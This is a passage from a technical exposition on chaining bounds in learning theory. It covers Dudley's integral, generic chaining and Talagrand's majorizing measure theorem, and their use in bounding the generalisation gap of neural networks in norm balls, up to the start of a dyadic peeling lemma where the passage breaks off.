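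The sum over scales is usually written as an integral. The interval from 2^(−(j+1)) to 2^(−j) has length 2^(−j)/2, and throughout it the covering number is at least N_j (taking each net as small as possible). The j-th term of the sum is therefore at most twice the integral of √(log N(ε)) over this interval. For a given α, take J as large as possible with 2^(−(J+1)) ≥ α. The remainder 2^(−J) is then less than 4α, and

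Rad ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(log N(ε)) dε,

where the integral runs from α to 1. This holds for every α between 0 and 1, so one can choose the α that makes the right-hand side smallest. (For α above 1/4 the bound exceeds 1 and is trivially true.)

The truncation level α is the scale at which the chain stops. When log N(ε) = 1/ε², the integral equals log(1/α), which grows without bound as α approaches zero. Choosing α = 1/√n keeps the integral finite and adds only 4/√n to the bound. For a ball in p dimensions, log N(ε) grows only like p log(1/ε), so the integral converges even with α = 0.

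Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, trace this bound to ideas that Richard Dudley published in 1967 and state it for Gaussian processes. A process is Gaussian if every weighted sum of finitely many of its variables is Gaussian. Replacing the random signs in X_W with independent standard Gaussian variables gives a Gaussian process with the same distance d. Guédon and Prochno also present Vladimir Sudakov's lower bound, which states that the expected supremum of a Gaussian process is at least a constant times ε√(log N(ε)) for every ε. On a graph of √(log N(ε)) against ε, Dudley's bound is the area under the curve, and Sudakov's is the area of the largest rectangle that fits beneath it.

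The two areas can differ by more than a constant factor. If log N(ε) = 1/ε² for ε between 1/√p and 1, every such rectangle has area 1, while the area under the curve is (log p)/2. The true value can lie strictly between them, and covering numbers alone do not determine where. Van Handel (2015) notes in *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity* that two sets can have comparable covering numbers even though a Gaussian process behaves very differently on them.

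### Admissible sequences and the γ₂ functional

Generic chaining, developed by Michel Talagrand, keeps the chain but changes how the errors add up. It fixes the number of points in each net instead of the radius. For a set T with distance d, an admissible sequence consists of subsets T_0, T_1, T_2, … such that T_0 has one point and T_k has at most 2^(2^k) points for k ≥ 1. The maximum sizes are therefore 1, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …. After 4, each is the square of the one before, so √(log size), the factor in the maximal inequality, is multiplied by √2 from one level to the next.

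Write d(t, T_k) for the distance from t to the nearest point of T_k. The γ₂ functional is

γ₂(T) = inf sup_t Σ_k 2^(k/2) d(t, T_k),

where the infimum runs over all admissible sequences. For each point t, this adds up the errors along t's own chain, and only then takes the worst point. van Handel obtains Dudley's bound by moving the supremum inside the sum. Each level then pays for the point that it approximates worst, even when different levels have different worst points. Suppose that one point has weighted errors of 1 and 0.1 at two levels, and another has 0.1 and 1. Either chain costs 1.1, but adding the worst error at each level gives 2.

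γ₂ is therefore never larger than a constant times Dudley's integral. Dirksen (2013), in *Tail bounds via generic chaining*, records this comparison and notes that the reverse fails in general. The price of the improvement is that γ₂ is hard to calculate. Dudley's bound allows one to find a good net at each scale separately. For γ₂, nets at different levels have to complement one another, so that a point with a large error at one level has small errors elsewhere. *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) calls Dudley's inequality the most naive bound on the chaining functional, but also notes that it is widely used because it makes explicit computations easy.

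### Proof of the generic chaining bound

The upper bound is that a mean-zero process with sub-Gaussian increments has an expected supremum of at most a constant times γ₂(T). Apart from the constants, the proof is Guédon and Prochno's. They define the expected supremum over an infinite set as the largest expected supremum over its finite subsets, so it is enough to prove the bound for finite sets. Let t_0 be the single point of T_0, and let π_k(t) be the point of T_k nearest to t. The chain runs from t_0 through π_1(t), π_2(t) and so on until it reaches t.

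Call a link at level k bad if

|X_{π_k(t)} − X_{π_{k−1}(t)}| > u 2^(k/2) d(π_k(t), π_{k−1}(t)).

By the sub-Gaussian tail bound, a given link is bad with probability at most 2 exp(−u² 2^(k−1)). Level k has at most 2^(2^(k+1)) links. The number of links and the tail bound thus both have exponents that double from level to level, and for large enough u the tail bound wins at every level. The union bound over all links at all levels gives a total failure probability of at most

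Σ_k 2 · 2^(2^(k+1)) exp(−u² 2^(k−1)),

where k starts at 1. The first term is 32 exp(−u²). For u ≥ 3 the later terms are tiny in comparison, and the whole sum is below 33 exp(−u²).

If no link is bad, then every t satisfies X_t − X_{t_0} ≤ uS, where S is the supremum over t of Σ_k 2^(k/2) d(π_k(t), π_{k−1}(t)). By the triangle inequality, each link has length at most d(t, T_k) + d(t, T_{k−1}), so S ≤ (1 + √2)γ₂(T) for the best admissible sequence.

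We bound the expected supremum by integrating the tail bound over u. The probability that the supremum exceeds uS is at most 1 for u < 3 and at most 33 exp(−u²) for u ≥ 3, so the expected supremum is at most 3.001 S, or about 7.3 γ₂(T). Subtracting X_{t_0} does not change the expectation because X_{t_0} has mean zero.

### High-probability version

The proof also bounds the supremum with high probability, but the result is wasteful because u multiplies the whole of S. Dirksen proves a sharper statement. There are constants C and D such that, for every u ≥ 1,

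sup_t |X_t − X_{t_0}| ≤ C γ₂(T) + u D diam(T)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−u²/2), where diam(T) is the largest distance between two points of T. Only the diameter now grows with the required confidence. It is at most 2γ₂(T) and often much smaller. In a ball of radius R in 10,000 dimensions, for example, γ₂ is of order 100R and the diameter is 2R. A failure probability of one in 10,000 requires u = 4.3, which adds a multiple of 8.6R instead of multiplying the whole bound by 4.3.

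Dirksen applies chaining to the higher moments of the supremum. A union bound adds more than a high moment already allows only when it covers many points, so the proof can skip the first few levels of the chain and bound them by the size of a single increment. The method uses only the tails of individual increments, so it also covers unbounded or dependent observations. For losses between 0 and 1 and independent examples, McDiarmid's inequality already supplies the confidence term. The constants are not optimised and are far from practical. The proof gives C ≤ 86 and D ≤ 9 before both are multiplied by √e.

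### Talagrand's lower bound

For Gaussian processes, generic chaining loses no more than a constant factor. Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem states that there are absolute constants c and C such that every mean-zero Gaussian process satisfies

c γ₂(T) ≤ E sup_t X_t ≤ C γ₂(T),

where d(s, t) is the root-mean-square size of X_s − X_t. The distances between points thus determine the expected supremum up to a constant, and some sequence of nets always achieves it.

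According to Guédon and Prochno, Xavier Fernique conjectured a result of this kind as early as 1974, but many mathematicians regarded majorizing measures as exotic and opaque. Gilles Pisier encouraged Talagrand to work on the conjecture in 1983, and Talagrand proved it in 1985. He later found a more elementary proof and, around 2000, replaced the measures with admissible sequences. The lower bound is harder to prove than the upper bound. Van Handel explains that its proof builds the nets by repeatedly dividing T into pieces, using the expected supremum over each piece to decide where to cut.

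The theorem's upper bound applies to any mean-zero process with sub-Gaussian increments, as *Cover times and generic chaining* (2012) points out, but the proof of the lower bound relies on Sudakov's inequality and other properties of Gaussian processes.

### The majorizing-measure form

An equivalent form of the theorem replaces nets by a probability distribution π on T. It states that, up to absolute constants, the expected supremum of a Gaussian process equals

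inf_π sup_t ∫ √(log(1/π(B(t, ε)))) dε,

where B(t, ε) is the ball of radius ε around t and the integral runs over all ε > 0. In learning theory π is called a prior. The integrand is large when the prior gives little mass to the neighbourhood of t, so the best prior has to spread its mass in a way that serves every point at every scale.

At a single scale, prior mass and covering numbers measure nearly the same thing. If π puts equal mass on each of the N points of an ε-net, every ball of radius ε contains at least one of these points and so has mass at least 1/N. Conversely, suppose every ball of radius ε has mass at least m. Then the earlier argument bounding the covering number of a Euclidean ball, with mass in place of volume, gives a 2ε-net of at most 1/m points.

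The integral's advantage over covering numbers appears when the scales are summed, because the point t stays fixed across all of them. The integral also has a separate value for each network, which is the starting point for bounds specific to the trained network.

Li and Xu add truncation to this form for random signs and allow each function its own truncation level. Choosing the levels individually changes the worst case by at most a factor of 2. Suppose that, with individual levels, the truncation level plus the integral is at most M for every function. Then the level and the integral are each at most M. Raising every level to M cannot increase the integrals, so the new total is at most 2M.

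### When generic chaining gives a better bound

For a Euclidean ball of radius R in p dimensions, generic chaining improves on Dudley's integral by at most a constant factor. The process X_t = Σ_i g_i t_i, where the g_i are independent standard Gaussian variables, has the ordinary Euclidean distance as its metric d. Its supremum over the ball is R times the length of the vector g, and the expected supremum is just below R√p. By the generic chaining bound, γ₂ is therefore at least a constant times R√p. Dudley's integral has the same order. With the covering number bounded by (3R/ε)^p, the integral of √(p log(3R/ε)) from 0 to R is about 1.4 R√p.

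An ellipsoid is the standard example where the two bounds differ. Let it be the set of points with Σ_i t_i²/b_i² ≤ 1, where b_1 ≥ b_2 ≥ … ≥ b_p are its semi-axes. The supremum of X_t is √(Σ_i b_i² g_i²), and both its expected value and γ₂ are of order √(Σ_i b_i²). Van Handel uses known estimates of the covering numbers to show that Dudley's bound is of order Σ_i b_i/√i. When every b_i equals R, both bounds are of order R√p, matching the calculation for the ball. When b_i = 1/√i, Dudley's bound is of order Σ_i 1/i, or about log p, while γ₂ is of order √(log p). For p = 2^20, or about a million dimensions, log p is 20 and √(log p) is about 4.5, using base-2 logarithms.

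Grouping the axes explains the difference. Let block m contain axes 2^m to 2^(m+1) − 1, which makes 20 blocks for p = 2^20 (the one axis left over does not matter). Block m has 2^m axes, none longer than 2^(−m/2). If a point could use the full length of the axes in a block, that block would contribute about 2^(−m/2) × √(2^m) = 1 to the supremum. Dudley's bound counts this amount for every block, for a total of 20. But the ellipsoid condition limits the blocks jointly. If a point uses a fraction a_m of the available length in block m, then Σ_m a_m² is at most 1. The contributions therefore add up to at most Σ_m a_m, which is no more than √20 ≈ 4.5 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

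Dudley's bound can diverge even when the expected supremum stays bounded. This happens with slightly shorter axes, b_i = 1/(√i log(i + 1)), for which the bound grows like log log p as the dimension p increases. For the set of points with Σ_i |t_i| ≤ 1, Dudley's bound is too large by a factor of order log p.

| Set in p dimensions | Dudley's bound | γ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Round ball of radius R | R√p | R√p |
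| Ellipsoid, semi-axes 1/√i | log p | √(log p) |
| Ellipsoid, semi-axes 1/(√i log(i + 1)) | log log p | bounded |
| Points with Σ_i \|t_i\| ≤ 1 | (log p)^(3/2) | √(log p) |

For convex sets, van Handel recovers some of this loss by using the covering numbers of thinner subsets of the original set, with a different subset at each scale. For an ellipsoid, these subsets lie inside multiples of another ellipsoid whose semi-axes are the squares of the original ones, and the resulting bound has the same order as γ₂. However, the method no longer improves on Dudley's bound after a small shift of the corners of the last set in the table.

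Some gains credited to generic chaining come from using separate distances for different parts of a process's increments. *Free Energy Universality in Tensor Estimation via Generic Chaining* (Zou and Reeves, 2026) studies processes whose increments have a Gaussian part and a heavier exponential part. It uses generic chaining to measure each part with its own distance, whereas a classical argument with a single distance gives a bound larger by a factor that grows as a power of the problem size. The paper then bounds both chaining functionals by entropy integrals, so its improvement comes entirely from keeping the two distances separate and would remain if the supremum were moved inside the sum.

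If we use βK‖W − W′‖_F in place of the true distance between losses, the Frobenius ball remains a round ball with a different radius, and generic chaining can improve only the constant. Improving the rate would require the true distances, which may be very small in many directions of weight space.

### Why the bound need not be tight

Talagrand's lower bound applies to Gaussian processes, but Rademacher complexity uses random signs. A sum of losses with random signs can never exceed the sum of their absolute values, but a sum with Gaussian weights can. Suppose that n networks each have loss 1 on a different training example and 0 on all the others. With random signs, the largest of the n sums is 1 unless every sign is negative. With Gaussian weights, the largest sum is the maximum of n Gaussian variables, which grows like √(2 log n) and is nearly 5 on average for n = 1,000,000.

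Bednorz and Latała (2013), in *On the boundedness of Bernoulli processes*, settled how far this effect goes, a question that had been open for about 25 years. Up to a constant, the best bound for random signs splits each point into two parts, using the sum of absolute values for one and the Gaussian bound for the other. *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes* (2023) notes that these two quantities are completely different in nature and that there is no canonical way to split a set. Li and Xu bound the largest gap from below using a simpler comparison with Gaussian processes, which loses a factor of √(log n).

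Even with a good estimate of distances between losses, the chaining bound can be too large, because it uses root-mean-square differences while the gap depends on average differences. Li and Xu construct an example in which one common outcome has probability 1 − q and at least 8n rare outcomes share the remaining probability q equally. Every function has loss 0 on the common outcome, and the set includes a function for every pattern of zeros and ones on the rare outcomes. Two functions that disagree on all rare outcomes differ by q on average, but their root-mean-square difference is √q. The expected largest gap is between 7q/8 and 2q, while the chaining bound is at least √q/2 for any prior. With q = n^(−1/4) and a million examples, the gap is of order 0.03 and the bound is of order 0.18, and truncation does not remove the discrepancy.

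In another of their examples, chaining gives the right order. The data take d equally likely values, with d no larger than n, and the set of functions contains all 2^d patterns of zeros and ones on those values. The expected largest gap and the chaining bound are then both of order √(d/n). So no general argument can improve the chaining bound for every set of functions, but the bound may be far too large for a particular set. Replacing the true distances with larger ones, as happens when using the parameter Lipschitz constant, can loosen the bound further, because Talagrand's lower bound then applies to a process with larger increments than the original.

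## The bound for a fixed ball and its square-root dependence on sample size

Chaining applies to any process with sub-Gaussian increments, and the generalisation gap is such a process when viewed as a function of the weights. For a Frobenius ball of fixed radius R, the bound then follows from the parameter Lipschitz constant K and the metric entropy of the ball, which is at most p log(3R/ε).

### The increments of the gap

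Take two weight settings W and W′ in the ball, and let D_i be the difference between their losses on the i-th training example. Then

gap(W) − gap(W′) = (1/n) Σ (E D_i − D_i),

which is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. No D_i exceeds a = βK‖W − W′‖_F in size, so each term lies in an interval of length 2a. Hoeffding's lemma, the main step behind Hoeffding's inequality, states that a mean-zero variable Y in an interval of length b satisfies E exp(λY) ≤ exp(λ²b²/8). Applying it to each of the n terms with b = 2a and multiplying the results gives

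E exp(λ(gap(W) − gap(W′))) ≤ exp(λ²a²/(2n)).

The increments of the gap are therefore sub-Gaussian with size βK‖W − W′‖_F/√n. In the running example with R = √10, the gaps of two networks at distance 0.01 could in principle differ by 0.06, but the sub-Gaussian size of their difference is only 0.00003 because changes on different examples largely cancel.

### Chaining over the ball

The chain starts at the network whose weights are all zero. It lies within R of every other network, and its gap has mean zero because it does not depend on the data. Level j of the chain uses a net of the ball at radius R · 2^(−j), which needs at most (3 · 2^j)^p points. As before, a link at level j has length at most three times this radius, and there are at most N_j² links, where N_j is the size of the net. By the maximal inequality, the expected largest change in the gap at level j is at most

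6βKR · 2^(−j) √(p log(3 · 2^j) / n).

After J levels, the remaining change in the gap is at most 2βKR · 2^(−J), which vanishes as J grows. The sum of 2^(−j) √(log(3 · 2^j)) over all levels is about 1.55, and the first two levels supply two thirds of it. The expected largest gap in the ball is therefore at most 9.4 βKR√(p/n). McDiarmid's inequality turns this into a statement about a single training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every W in the ball satisfies

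gap(W) ≤ 9.4 βKR √(p/n) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

The complexity term, which contains p, K and R, reflects the size of the set of networks. The confidence term is the bound for a single fixed network. With a million examples, lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises this term only from 0.0015 to 0.0037. Chaining bounds often have these two parts. For example, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add a term for the failure probability to an entropy integral.

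With the value of K for the joint ball, KR equals BL(R/√L)^L, which is L times the largest output of any network in the ball. In the running example, √(p/n) is 0.1. Without the factor 9.4, the complexity term is about 100,000 for R = 10, where KR is a million, and about 1.0 for R = √10, where KR is 10. Neither value is informative, because the loss never exceeds 1.

### The logarithm that chaining removes

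A single net of radius ε gives a similar bound with an extra logarithm. Each net point lies within R of the zero network, so the maximal inequality bounds the expected largest gap in the net by βKR√(2p log(3R/ε)/n). Moving from a net point to a nearby network adds at most 2βKε. To keep this second part at order √(p/n), ε has to shrink as n grows. With ε = R√(p/n), the total is

βKR √(p/n) · (√(log(9n/p)) + 2).

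Chaining replaces the bracket with a constant, which removes a factor of order √(log(n/p)). Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, makes the same comparison for functions that form a k-dimensional vector space on the sample. A single net gives a bound of 2√(k log n / n), and Dudley's integral gives a constant times √(k/n).

Chaining improves how the bound depends on n, but not its value at realistic sample sizes. With n/p = 100, the bracket is 4.6, about half the chaining constant of 9.4. With these constants, chaining gives the smaller bound only when n/p exceeds about 7 × 10²².

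### Using the limit on the loss

The linear dependence on K is avoidable. At the coarsest levels, the chain allows for loss differences as large as βKR, which is a million in the larger ball, although no two losses can differ by more than 1. Measuring distance by the losses themselves corrects this. If two weight settings lie within ε/(βK) of each other, their losses differ by at most ε. The covering number of the set of losses at scale ε is therefore at most (3βKR/ε)^p, provided that ε is no larger than βKR. Dudley's integral now stops at 1, and for βKR ≥ 1 it is at most

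∫ √(p log(3βKR/ε)) dε ≤ √(p (log(3βKR) + 1)),

because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and log(1/ε) averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. Symmetrisation doubles the resulting bound on the Rademacher complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, every W in the ball then satisfies

gap(W) ≤ 34 √(p log(3βKR) / n) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

Without the constant, the complexity term is 0.39 for R = 10 and 0.18 for R = √10. The ratio between the values for the two balls has fallen from 100,000 to about 2.

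The constant of 34 is large because the chain begins with very coarse nets. With this constant included, the bound is about 13 in the larger ball and 6.3 in the smaller one, both vacuous. A chain can instead begin with a net so fine that every loss in the ball is within 0.01 of the loss at some net point. A union bound over this net contributes 0.31 in the larger ball and 0.20 in the smaller one, and the later links add about 0.03 and 0.02 in total. With the confidence term, the bounds are 0.34 and 0.22, with no constants omitted. The same net without further links gives 0.33 and 0.22, so chaining gains nothing in this example. It removes about half of log(n/p) from the logarithm, which is 2.3, whereas log(3βKR) is 14.9 in the larger ball and 3.4 in the smaller one.

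Depth still matters in the logarithmic form because

log(3βKR) = log(3βBL) + L log(R/√L).

For R = 10, the two parts are 3.4 and 11.5. If the average squared norm per layer stays at 10, each additional layer raises the logarithm by slightly more than 1.15 and adds about 1,000 weights. Going from 10 to 20 layers then raises the bound from 0.39 to 0.74, roughly in proportion to depth, while the linear form rises from 100,000 to 28 billion. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) contains a covering bound with the same structure. For width M and input dimension d, the bound is (L + d)M² times the logarithm of a product over layers, which contributes a further factor of L.

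The linear form is smaller only when βKR is below about 1.1, which hardly ever happens with a useful loss. For example, a ramp loss with margin γ has β = 1/γ, and it can be zero only if at least one network in the ball produces an output as large as γ. The largest output in the ball is B(R/√L)^L, so if some network reaches the margin, βB(R/√L)^L is at least 1 and βKR is at least L.

In the logarithmic form, the number of weights affects the bound more than their size does, so removing weights tightens it. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) applies parameter counting to networks with separate limits on the number of non-zero weights and on the spectral norm of each layer. A similar calculation works for the joint ball. If at most h of the p weights are non-zero, there are at most (ep/h)^h ways to choose their positions, and each choice leaves a ball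 in h dimensions. With h = 1,000 and R = 10, the positions contribute about 3,300 to the entropy and the weights about 14,900, which reduces the bound from 0.39 to 0.13.

### Lipschitz-parameterised classes

Both forms are special cases of a lemma that Long and Sedghi state for any set of functions with a Lipschitz parameterisation. They call a set of functions (A, d)-Lipschitz parameterised if a map from the unit ball of some norm in d dimensions produces every function in the set, and moving the parameters by a distance t changes a function's value by at most At. Dividing the weights by R turns the Frobenius ball into a unit ball, so the losses of the networks in the ball form a (βKR, p)-Lipschitz parameterised set. The lemma gives a complexity term of order A√(d/n) for every A, and one of order √(d log A / n) when A is at least 5 and n is large enough.

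Long and Sedghi take the logarithmic bound from work by Evarist Giné and Armelle Guillou, and remark that the standard use of Dudley's integral gives an exponentially worse dependence on A. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* stops the integral earlier, at the largest root-mean-square value that any function in the set takes on the sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, this value is at most 1, which restores the logarithmic dependence on A. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University state the bound for a general process, with the diameter of the set as the integral's upper limit.

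The main theorem of Long and Sedghi applies to the neighbourhood introduced earlier, where layers start with spectral norm 1 and the spectral norms of their changes add up to at most D. The losses there are (βDe^D, p)-Lipschitz parameterised, and taking the logarithm turns the exponential into a linear term. For D ≥ 5, the gap is at most a constant times

√((p(D + log β) + log(1/δ)) / n).

The choice of centre can change the bound considerably. For the ten identity matrices considered earlier, the smallest ball around zero has radius 17.9, and log(3βKR) is 20.7. If training starts at these matrices and D is 5, the corresponding logarithm is at most 7.7. Ignoring constants, this reduces the bound from 0.46 to 0.28. Centring the ball at the initial weights is valid only if they do not depend on the training data.

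Long and Sedghi widened the layers of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured the gap between training and test error. The gap increased with the product pD but stayed almost flat as p increased, because wider networks tended to end up closer to their initial weights. This makes pD a plausible indicator of which networks generalise better, but it does not show that the bound is close to the measured gaps.

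### Where the square root comes from

The average of n independent numbers, each with standard deviation s, has standard deviation s/√n, because variances add and averaging divides their sum by n². Even a single network whose loss varies between examples therefore has a generalisation gap of order 1/√n. Chaining preserves this rate because every link has the same factor 1/√n, and the sum over levels is finite for a ball in a fixed number of dimensions.

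Four times as much data therefore halves the bound. In the larger ball, lowering the complexity term from 0.39 to 0.05 means going from one million examples to about 60 million. If the network grows with the data, the bound shrinks more slowly. For instance, with p = √n, √(p/n) shrinks like n^(−1/4).

Sets of functions that cannot be described by a fixed number of parameters can have much larger entropies. Suppose the metric entropy at scale ε is ε^(−q). Level j of the chain then contributes about 2^(−j) · 2^(qj/2)/√n. For q below 2, these contributions shrink geometrically, so the coarse levels dominate and the rate remains 1/√n. At q = 2, every level contributes equally, and the bound has the order log n/√n found earlier. For q above 2, the finest levels dominate, and the chain has to stop at some scale α. The bound is then of order α + α^(1−q/2)/√n. This is smallest when α is about n^(−1/q),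 which gives a rate of n^(−1/q).

| Exponent q | One net | Chaining | One net, n = 1,000,000 | Chaining, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 2 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) log n | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 4 | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/4) | 0.100 | 0.032 |

The figures omit constants. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* derives the same rates, except that it prints √(log n / n) for q = 2, where the integral gives log n/√n. The set of non-decreasing functions is an example with q = 1, up to a logarithmic factor. For this set, Kakade obtains (log n / n)^(1/3) from a single net and √(log n / n) from chaining. With a million examples, these are about 0.024 and 0.004.

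Smoothness determines q for many classical sets. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tsybakov (2013), in *Empirical entropy, minimax regret and minimax risk*, give the example of functions of d variables with bounded derivatives of order k, for which q = d/k. With ten input variables, q is below 2 only if k is greater than 5. The entropy of a Frobenius ball with fixed p grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, but it has the number of weights as a factor.

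Statisticians call a set of functions Donsker if a central limit theorem holds for all its averages jointly. An exponent below 2 is a standard sufficient condition. Above 2, the slower rate may come from the entropy bound rather than the learning method. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) describes a gap between the upper and lower bounds that general entropy arguments give in this range. The paper proves that choosing the function with the smallest training loss achieves the best possible rate for some sets with additional structure, although a 1993 counter-example by Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart had led to a long-standing belief that this method was poor in this range.

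### Faster rates when the variance is small

Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary as much as numbers between 0 and 1 can. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance v of the loss. For one fixed network, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap(W) ≤ √(2v log(1/δ) / n) + log(1/δ) / (3n).

For v = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and a million examples, this is 0.0003 instead of 0.0015. If the variance is close to zero, only the term of order 1/n remains. A loss between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its square, so its variance is at most its expected value μ. Networks with a small expected loss therefore have a small variance.

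Suppose a similar bound holds over the whole ball, μ ≤ t + √(2μA) + A/3, where t is the training loss and A is of order p/n up to logarithms. If t is zero, solving for μ gives μ ≤ 2.7A, which shrinks at a rate of nearly 1/n. If t stays at 0.05 as n grows, the bound on the gap μ − t contains a term of order √A, so it shrinks only like 1/√n.

For Lipschitz-parameterised sets, Long and Sedghi state such a result as a relative-error bound. For any η > 0, there is a constant C such that, for large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the ball has expected loss at most

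(1 + η) · (training loss) + C(p log(βKRn) + log(1/δ)) / n.

In the larger ball with a training loss of zero, the complexity part without C is 0.28 for a million examples and 0.003 for 100 million. The square-root bound is 0.39 and 0.039 for the same sample sizes. But for a network with a training loss of 0.05, η = 0.1 adds 0.005 at every sample size.

When no network fits the data, fast rates concern the excess risk instead, which is the expected loss of the trained network minus the smallest expected loss in the set. Let W* be a network that attains this minimum. The relevant variance is now the variance of the difference between the losses of W and W*. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) explains the usual assumption, a Bernstein condition, which bounds this variance by a multiple of the excess risk of W. Nearly optimal networks then have nearly the same loss as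 W* on most examples.

Under this condition, we only need to consider networks whose losses lie within a root-mean-square distance √r of those of W*. Dudley's integral now stops at √r instead of 1, so for a p-dimensional set it contributes a term of order √(rp/n), apart from logarithms. An excess risk of size r is possible only if fluctuations within this neighbourhood are at least about as large as r. Setting r equal to √(rp/n) gives r = p/n. For entropy ε^(−q) with q below 2, the same calculation gives n^(−2/(2+q)). Rakhlin and colleagues prove this rate for the square loss, using a method that builds a net from one part of the data, fits a function by least squares in each cell using another part, and combines the fitted functions using a third. For q above 2, the rate is n^(−1/q) in general, but it stays at n^(−2/(2+q)) if the set contains the true regression function. For q = 4, these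 rates are n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/3) respectively.

According to *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021), minimising the training loss over a convex, bounded Donsker class cannot learn any function in the class faster than the rate for a fixed number of parameters without further assumptions. In convex classes that are not Donsker, it cannot reach that rate.

The Bernstein condition is mild when the set of functions is convex and the expected loss is strongly convex, but neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex set. Representing the average of two networks usually takes a network of twice the width. The condition can also fail in simple cases, such as when the labels are fair coin flips. A classifier that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1 then both have zero excess risk, but the difference between their errors is +1 or −1 with equal probability,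 so its variance is 1.

Other assumptions can take its place. *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* (2026), on a method for training generative models, uses an approximate Bernstein condition, which bounds the mean squared distance from the best network by twice the excess risk plus four times the approximation error. The approximation error measures how far the best network is from the true target. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) instead assumes a hard margin, which rules out inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. Its excess-risk bound, like the fixed-ball bound, uses the Lipschitz constant of the map from weights to functions.

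Li and Xu object that this kind of localisation shrinks the radius of the set but not its dimension, so it cannot explain why networks with more weights than examples generalise. The number of weights, p, remains in the numerator of the bound. With twice as many weights as examples (p = 2n), a rate of p/n equals 2 before any logarithmic factor is included.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The fixed-ball theorem requires a bounded loss, bounded inputs and independent examples. Ding, Li and Xue (2024), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, prove versions of Dudley's bound for unbounded functions. They choose a level M, apply chaining to the part of each function where F, an upper limit on all the functions at once, is at most M, and bound the rest by its average size. Apart from constants, this adds to the entropy integral the smallest value over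 M of

(M/n) · (metric entropy at a coarse scale) + E[F · 1(F > M)],

where 1(F > M) is 1 when F exceeds M and 0 otherwise. For a loss between 0 and 1, M = 1 makes the last term zero. For heavy-tailed losses, a larger M reduces the part left out but increases the entropy part.

Their treatment of parameterised sets also allows the Lipschitz constant to vary with the input. In the Frobenius ball, moving the weights by a distance t changes the loss on input x by at most β‖x‖√L(R/√L)^(L−1)t, so the constant is proportional to the length of x. One can then assume that very long inputs are rare enough, instead of requiring every input to have length at most B. *Higher-order Yurinskii coupling* (2026) also relaxes boundedness, with a tail bound for suprema that lets the examples have different distributions and requires only that the probability of F exceeding u falls like exp(−u^r) for some r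 > 0. The leading term depends on the root-mean-square size of the functions and not on F.

Ding and colleagues apply their bound to regression with deep ReLU networks and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold τ and linear beyond it. The noise may have infinite variance, as long as some moment of order above 1 is finite, and the probability of a large estimation error still falls as fast as for a Gaussian variable, for every sufficiently large τ. For depth L and width M, their rates depend on an effective sample size of

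n / ((LM)² log(LM)).

The number of weights p is roughly LM², so (LM)² is about Lp, the product that also governs the logarithmic form. With depth 10, width 32 and a million examples, the effective sample size is only 1.7.

Other recent results relax the noise conditions in regression. *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (Li, Liu and Shi, 2026) uses Dirksen's generic chaining bounds to extend optimal rates for networks with one hidden layer from bounded or Gaussian noise to sub-Gaussian noise. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues, 2025) gives an entropy-based error bound that also covers sub-exponential noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, and applies it to fully connected ReLU networks.

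Independence is harder to drop, because symmetrisation, Hoeffding's lemma and McDiarmid's inequality all rely on it. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) compares the dependent observations with independent copies, applies generic chaining to the copies, and bounds the difference separately. The part of the bound for the copies contains the γ₂ functional divided by √n, so this part keeps the square-root rate. The total bound also depends on how closely the copies match the original observations.

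## Dyadic peeling: from a fixed radius to the norm of the trained weights

The fixed-ball bound requires choosing a radius R before seeing the data, but the norm of the trained weights is known only after training. Choosing a large R to be safe loosens the bound. Suppose that R is 1,024 in the running example and training ends at norm √10. Without constants, the logarithmic form of the complexity term is then 0.78, compared with 0.18 for R = √10, and the linear form is about 10²⁵ instead of 1. If R is too small, the trained network may lie outside the ball, where the bound does not apply.

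Setting R equal to the trained norm after training is not valid. For each radius, the bound can fail on a fraction δ of samples, and these samples may differ from one radius to the next. If the bounds for 11 radii each failed independently on 5% of samples, 43% of samples would violate at least one bound. The trained norm depends on the sample, so training could end at a radius whose bound fails.

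Dyadic peeling avoids this problem by fixing a sequence of balls before training, each with twice the radius of the one before. We divide δ among the balls and apply the fixed-ball bound to each, using its share of δ as the failure probability. By the union bound, all these bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, we use the bound for the smallest ball in the sequence that contains the weights. That ball's radius is less than twice the trained norm, unless the weights lie in the innermost ball.

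Because the bounds hold together, one can train several networks with different amounts of weight decay and keep any of them.

### The peeling lemma

Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, prove a general version in which any function d with values between 0 and R can replace the norm. Let ψ(r; δ) be a bound that never decreases as r grows or as δ shrinks. Suppose that for every fixed r and δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

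gap(f) ≤ ψ(r; δ) for every f with d(f) ≤ r.

Choose a floor r₀ between 0 and R. In the form that Li and Xu give, the lemma states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies
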